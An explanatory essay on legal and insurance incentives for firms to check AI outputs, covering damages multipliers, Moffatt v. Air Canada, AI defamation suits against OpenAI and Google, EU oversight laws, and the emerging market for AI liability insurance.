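A firm that can't pay for very large losses is also too careless about them. In the earlier example, most errors cost $30 but one in 100,000 costs $10 million, for a true average of $130. A firm with only $2 million can't lose more than that, so the $10 million error adds $20 to its average instead of $100. The firm will act as if an error costs $50 and choose the middle setting, although the true average would justify flagging anything doubtful.

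A proposed change in the law could make this problem worse. According to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026), in July 2026 Delaware officials proposed a legal structure that would give corporate personhood to firms that run autonomously. Unless the rules require such a firm to hold money or insurance, someone it harms could win in court and collect nothing.

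### Raising the price of an error

Courts can make up for missing claims by increasing the successful ones. The standard formula is:

damages multiplier = 1 ÷ share of harmed people who recover

If 1% of the firm's customers recover their loss, the multiplier is 100 and each successful customer receives $15,000. The firm then pays an average of $150 for every error, as it would if everyone claimed.

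Nobody knows the share exactly, because some people never notice the harm. A rough figure may be good enough, because the invented firm will flag anything doubtful as long as an error costs it between $86 and $1,132. At a recovery rate of 1%, any multiplier from about 60 to 750 leads to the same checks. A more serious problem is that large awards attract more claims, including false ones. If the prospect of $15,000 led 10% of customers to recover, an error would cost the firm $1,500, and the firm would go back to reading every reply.

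A regulator could fine a firm for errors that customers never notice. It could spend about $23,500 on the kind of sampling audit described earlier, then charge the firm $150 for each error it estimates the firm sent. If it audited one randomly chosen month in ten, it would multiply the charge by ten. The firm and the regulator would probably argue over which errors count as serious, and a small firm might be unable to pay for ten months of harm at once.

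Collective actions combine many small claims into one case. If a faulty help article misleads 2,000 customers who each lose $150, their claims total $300,000. A lawyer who keeps 30% would earn $90,000 from the group but only $45 from a single customer. Combining claims works best when one cause explains all the errors, and is harder when each customer received a different wrong answer. In the United States, many companies' terms also require customers to go to arbitration individually. The settlement also has to make the firm pay for every customer's loss, including the losses of customers who never file a claim. If the firm keeps the unclaimed money, it again pays for only a small part of the harm.

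### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known ruling on a support chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claim decided by the Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022, and the same day Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, a discount for people who travel because of a death in the family. The chatbot answered that passengers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page with the real policy, which didn't allow applications after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price flights between Vancouver and Toronto and applied for the discount within a week, but the airline refused.

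Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information given by its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". Rivers held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it.

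The airline also pointed out that the correct rule was on the linked page. Rivers replied that customers had no reason to trust one part of the site more than another, and shouldn't have to check one against the other. That reasoning is a problem for any firm that expects its customers to catch its chatbot's mistakes. Air Canada also relied on its contract terms, but that defence failed because it never gave the tribunal a copy of the relevant ones.

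To win a claim of negligent misrepresentation, Moffatt had to prove that the airline owed a duty of care and carelessly gave a misleading answer, and that Moffatt lost money by reasonably relying on it. Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, but the decision doesn't identify any check the airline should have made. Sookman, a Canadian technology lawyer, considers this unfortunate, because Air Canada might have argued that it had trained and tested the chatbot properly. The airline gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked. The result was close to strict liability, since a wrong answer on the website was enough for the airline to lose.

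Sookman adds that the chatbot reportedly wasn't built with AI. The ruling therefore shows little about how much care a firm must take with a language model. The principle that companies answer for their software is much older. Sookman cites a US case in which a court held an insurer to a policy renewal its computer had issued.

Moffatt received C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. The award should have been C$20 higher. Rivers replaced Moffatt's correct total for the two full fares with one that was C$10 too low, then overstated one of the discounted fares by C$10.

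A sum this small can't influence an airline by itself. If one misled passenger in 100 recovered as much, each wrong answer would cost Air Canada about C$6.50 on average. Even that rate may be too high, since Moffatt had to pursue the claim for 15 months without a lawyer. The airline had also responded to the error a year before the ruling, in February 2023, after Moffatt sent a screenshot. An employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot.

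The ruling probably matters more for its publicity. Other customers now know they can bring such a claim, and firms know that blaming the chatbot is unlikely to work, although the tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts.

### False statements by ChatGPT and Google

Most of the later rulings concern defamation, in which an AI's output to one person contains a false statement about another. The victim may never have used the AI and may not find out about the statement.

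In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it falsely stated that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. A court in Georgia ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (Goldman, 2025) describes three independent reasons for the ruling. The journalist had seen repeated warnings and knew that ChatGPT invented things, so a reasonable reader in that position would not have taken the answer as fact. Walters had not shown that OpenAI took less care than a reasonable publisher would. He also admitted that the false answer had caused no actual loss.

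Walters had argued that it was negligent to release a model that OpenAI knew would make mistakes. The court replied that this would amount to strict liability, because a developer would have to pay for any error no matter how careful it had been. To prove negligence, a claimant must therefore name a precaution that the developer should have taken. Walters named none, and the court relied on unchallenged expert testimony that OpenAI's efforts to prevent such errors led the industry.

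Goldman objects that a company as large as OpenAI mostly sets the industry standard the court used to judge it. Hand's test avoids this problem because it compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it prevents, whatever competitors do. In 1932, Hand found that tugboat owners could be negligent for not carrying radios, even though most owners didn't carry them.

OpenAI's warnings may carry less weight in future cases. Tedone (2026), in *One year on, what Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations*, argues that as people trust AI more, it will be harder to claim that a reasonable user wouldn't believe its output. Tedone also doubts that Walters would have won in England, because a claimant there must show serious harm and the only person who saw the statement didn't believe it.

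The activist Robby Starbuck has got further with a claim against Google. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court refused in July to dismiss the case, which concerns 22 statements by Google's AI tools, including false accusations of sexual assault and other crimes. She did not find Google liable, because at this stage the court assumes that Starbuck's allegations are true and asks only whether the claim could conceivably succeed.

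The main difference from Walters is that Starbuck says he had already complained. He wrote to Google's legal department twice, in July and August 2025, before the tools made any of the 22 statements. As a public figure, Starbuck has to prove that Google knew the statements were false or recklessly disregarded whether they were. Adams held that ignored complaints could help prove this. Google relied on its warnings, as OpenAI had, but Adams wanted evidence of what the warnings said and which users had seen them.

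The case also shows how hard it is to count the people an AI has misled. Starbuck alleges that nearly 2.85 million users received false information about him, a number that came from Google's AI. Google pointed out that Starbuck was relying on a tool he accused of inventing things. Adams let the allegation stand for now, because Google may have records of how many users received the information.

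A court in Munich, Germany, has gone further and ordered Google to stop linking two publishing companies to fraud and subscription traps in its AI Overviews. PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation* dates the judgment to 28 May 2026. Some of the claims did not appear on any of the pages Google cited. The court treated the overview as Google's own statement, so Google could not use the protection that German law gives to ordinary search results. The judges reasoned that the publishers might otherwise have had nobody to sue, because no other website had made those claims.

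Google argued that the overview's AI label and links showed readers that they should check it. The judges disagreed, because readers had no reason to verify an answer that looked complete. They also noted that a search eight days after the publishers' formal complaint still produced similar claims. If Google repeats the claims, it could pay up to €250,000 for each violation. That gives Google a strong reason to block these claims, but less reason to look for errors that nobody has reported. *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026) reported in June that the ruling was not final and that Google would appeal.

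Google won an earlier German case. In September 2025, a court in Frankfurt rejected a complaint by plastic surgeons because it found that the overview was not false when read in full, though it accepted that Google could be liable for a false one.

Proof of financial loss could make a claim much stronger than Walters's. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* describes a suit that Wolf River Electric filed in March 2025. The company says customers cancelled contracts after Google searches led them to believe it had settled a case with the state's attorney general, who had never sued it.

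These cases suggest that a warning under the chat window is weak protection for a support firm. Walters lost partly because the reader already distrusted ChatGPT, but a customer who asks a shop about its own returns policy has good reason to believe the answer.

### Where the law still requires a person

European law combines liability with duties to involve people. The table compares four laws that firms often mention together but that require very different things.

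| Law | What it requires | Who must comply | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act, Article 20 | Qualified staff supervise complaints about moderation | Online platforms, except small firms | Since February 2024 |
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 22 | A person can step in when someone contests certain automated decisions | Organisations that make such decisions about people | Since May 2018 |
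| AI Act, Article 14 | People can oversee a high-risk system while it is in use | Developers, with related duties for organisations that use the system | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Product Liability Directive | Compensation, with no duty of human review | Makers of defective products, including software | New products, from 9 December 2026 |

The Digital Services Act lets platforms remove posts automatically but doesn't let them handle the resulting complaints by software alone. Having staff review only the complaints is far cheaper than having them review every removal. At YouTube's appeal rate in the spring of 2020, a platform would need to involve staff in only about 3% of removals.

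GDPR Article 22 covers decisions that software makes without meaningful human involvement and that have legal or similarly serious effects, such as refusing someone credit. A wrong answer about headphones is unlikely to be serious enough. The article generally forbids such decisions unless they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. Where a firm relies on a contract or consent, the person affected can give their side, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

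Article 14 of the AI Act comes closest to requiring oversight in advance. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, resist automation bias, override its output and stop it. They don't generally have to read each output, and the doubt discussed earlier about whether people can do what such rules require still applies.

These duties will also start later than planned. National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since July 2026 moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in employment, education and credit assessment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The law firm VdA reports that the date for AI built into regulated products is now 2 August 2028. Pinsent Masons' *Rules on ‘high-risk’ AI to be delayed under EU ‘omnibus’ deal* explains that human oversight is one of the delayed obligations. An ordinary support chatbot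 would usually fall outside the high-risk category anyway.

The new Product Liability Directive doesn't require victims to prove that a product's maker was careless, but it covers fewer kinds of loss. Victims still have to show that the product was defective and harmed them, though courts can presume a defect when the technology makes it too difficult to prove. The directive covers death, personal injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and the loss of data that isn't used for work. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, so a customer who loses $150 on headphones can't use it to recover the money.

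Suppose instead that the chatbot gives dangerous advice about charging the headphones and the battery sets fire to her desk. The directive covers this kind of damage. But under its introductory text, information is not a product, so a court would have to decide whether the chatbot's answer was only information or evidence of defective software.

None of these laws would normally require the invented firm to review its replies about returns or to repay the $150. Its customers would have to rely on national contract, consumer and negligence law, which has the same problem that nobody brings such small claims.

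### What insurers will cover

Insurance can weaken the effect of liability because the insurer pays the claims. Suppose 5% of the invented firm's customers recover $150 each. Claims come to $33,000 a month with the middle setting and $75,000 without any check. If the premium is the same either way, dropping the check saves the firm $13,900 and costs the insurer $42,000.

An insurer can prevent this by charging less to firms that check their output, but it has to verify that they do. The start-up AIUC sets standards for AI agents, has independent auditors try to make the agents fail, and offers insurance priced by how safe the agents are (Fortune, 2025). Catalini and colleagues call this kind of business Liability-as-a-Service, and expect the ability to insure and guarantee AI's work to become a major competitive advantage.

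Some policies cover only part of the risk. In May 2025, insurers at Lloyd's of London began offering a policy from the start-up Armilla that pays legal fees and damages when an AI tool harms a customer or another third party. The policy pays only if the tool performed worse than expected, according to *Insurers launch cover for losses caused by AI chatbot errors* (2025), a *Financial Times* article reprinted by Armilla. For example, it might pay if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%. The invented firm's chatbot has a steady 1% error rate, so on those terms the policy would not cover its ordinary errors.

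General technology policies sometimes cover AI too, but often with low limits. A broker quoted in the same article said a $5 million policy might pay no more than $25,000 for AI-related losses, enough to cover 166 customers at $150 each.

The specialist market grew in 2026. Armilla (2026) raised its maximum cover to $25 million in January. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* cites a report that stand-alone policies offer $2 million to $50 million of cover, for annual premiums of a few hundred to several hundred thousand dollars. These ranges are too wide to show what insurers charge for a given error rate. In November, the insurer Cowbell announced a policy for US businesses whose AI agents act on their behalf, according to Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026).

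Ordinary insurers have been preparing to exclude AI. Older liability policies may cover AI errors because nobody thought to rule them out. In July 2025, the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy language for US insurers, published exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, a category that usually includes defamation (Insurance Journal, 2026). A wrong promise about a refund causes a purely financial loss, which normally falls under errors and omissions insurance. The insurer Berkley has written a much wider AI exclusion for those policies.

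Rosanes, in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, reports that Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, found no regulatory filings by insurers for AI exclusions in mid-2025 and 4,078 by the end of July 2026, of which 2,369 were in force. The count includes each state's filings separately, so one insurer that files the same exclusion in many states adds many to the total. A filing lets an insurer use an exclusion but doesn't show how many customers' policies contain it. A Verisk executive who helped write the standard exclusions told Insurance Journal in July that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them.

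Having a person review AI outputs may not preserve the insurance cover. The broadest exclusion applies to any claim arising out of generative AI, and Rosanes gives the example of a contractor who used AI for a single estimate. The same wording could exclude a claim over a support reply that AI drafted, even if a worker read and approved it. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned in October that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

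*Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that by November, exclusions were spreading through both general liability and errors and omissions policies. *AI agents are moving faster than human oversight* (Snape, 2026) reports a warning from the broker Lockton that insurers may change how they assess and price autonomous transactions as human safeguards become less effective. A firm that plans to stop reviewing every output should therefore ask its insurer first, since the change could raise its premium or leave it without cover.

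### Whether liability changes how firms check

Lawyers are a useful test case because courts can punish them personally for invented citations, and checking a citation takes only minutes. Even so, McGuireWoods' *Insurance Claims Deserve Better Than an Algorithm's Opinion* (2026) cites a tracking website's estimate that people have submitted well over 1,600 AI fabrications to courts. Penalties haven't eliminated the problem, but we can't tell from the count whether they reduce it, because many more people now use AI for legal work, and judges and opponents look harder for fake cases. It would be better to compare the share of AI-assisted filings that contain an invented case before and after courts began imposing fines.

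The company cases are also hard to interpret. Air Canada promised to update its chatbot after a complaint, not after a ruling. Google's overview repeated similar claims after a formal legal warning, although eight days may have been too little time to fix the problem. OpenAI worked hard to reduce false answers, but it would have wanted a more accurate product even if nobody could sue. Researchers would need to compare similar firms that face different legal risks to isolate the effect of liability.

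A 1996 study by the economists Daniel Kessler and Mark McClellan found that when US states limited doctors' liability for malpractice, hospital spending on elderly patients with serious heart disease fell by 5% to 9%, with no substantial effect on deaths or complications. Fear of lawsuits had apparently led doctors to order care that did patients little good. Liability for AI errors could similarly lead firms to pay for reviews that would impress a judge but catch few mistakes.

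Insurers may be able to provide better evidence about AI because they can see both the checks and the claims of many firms. They could compare firms whose premiums depend on their checks with firms whose premiums don't.
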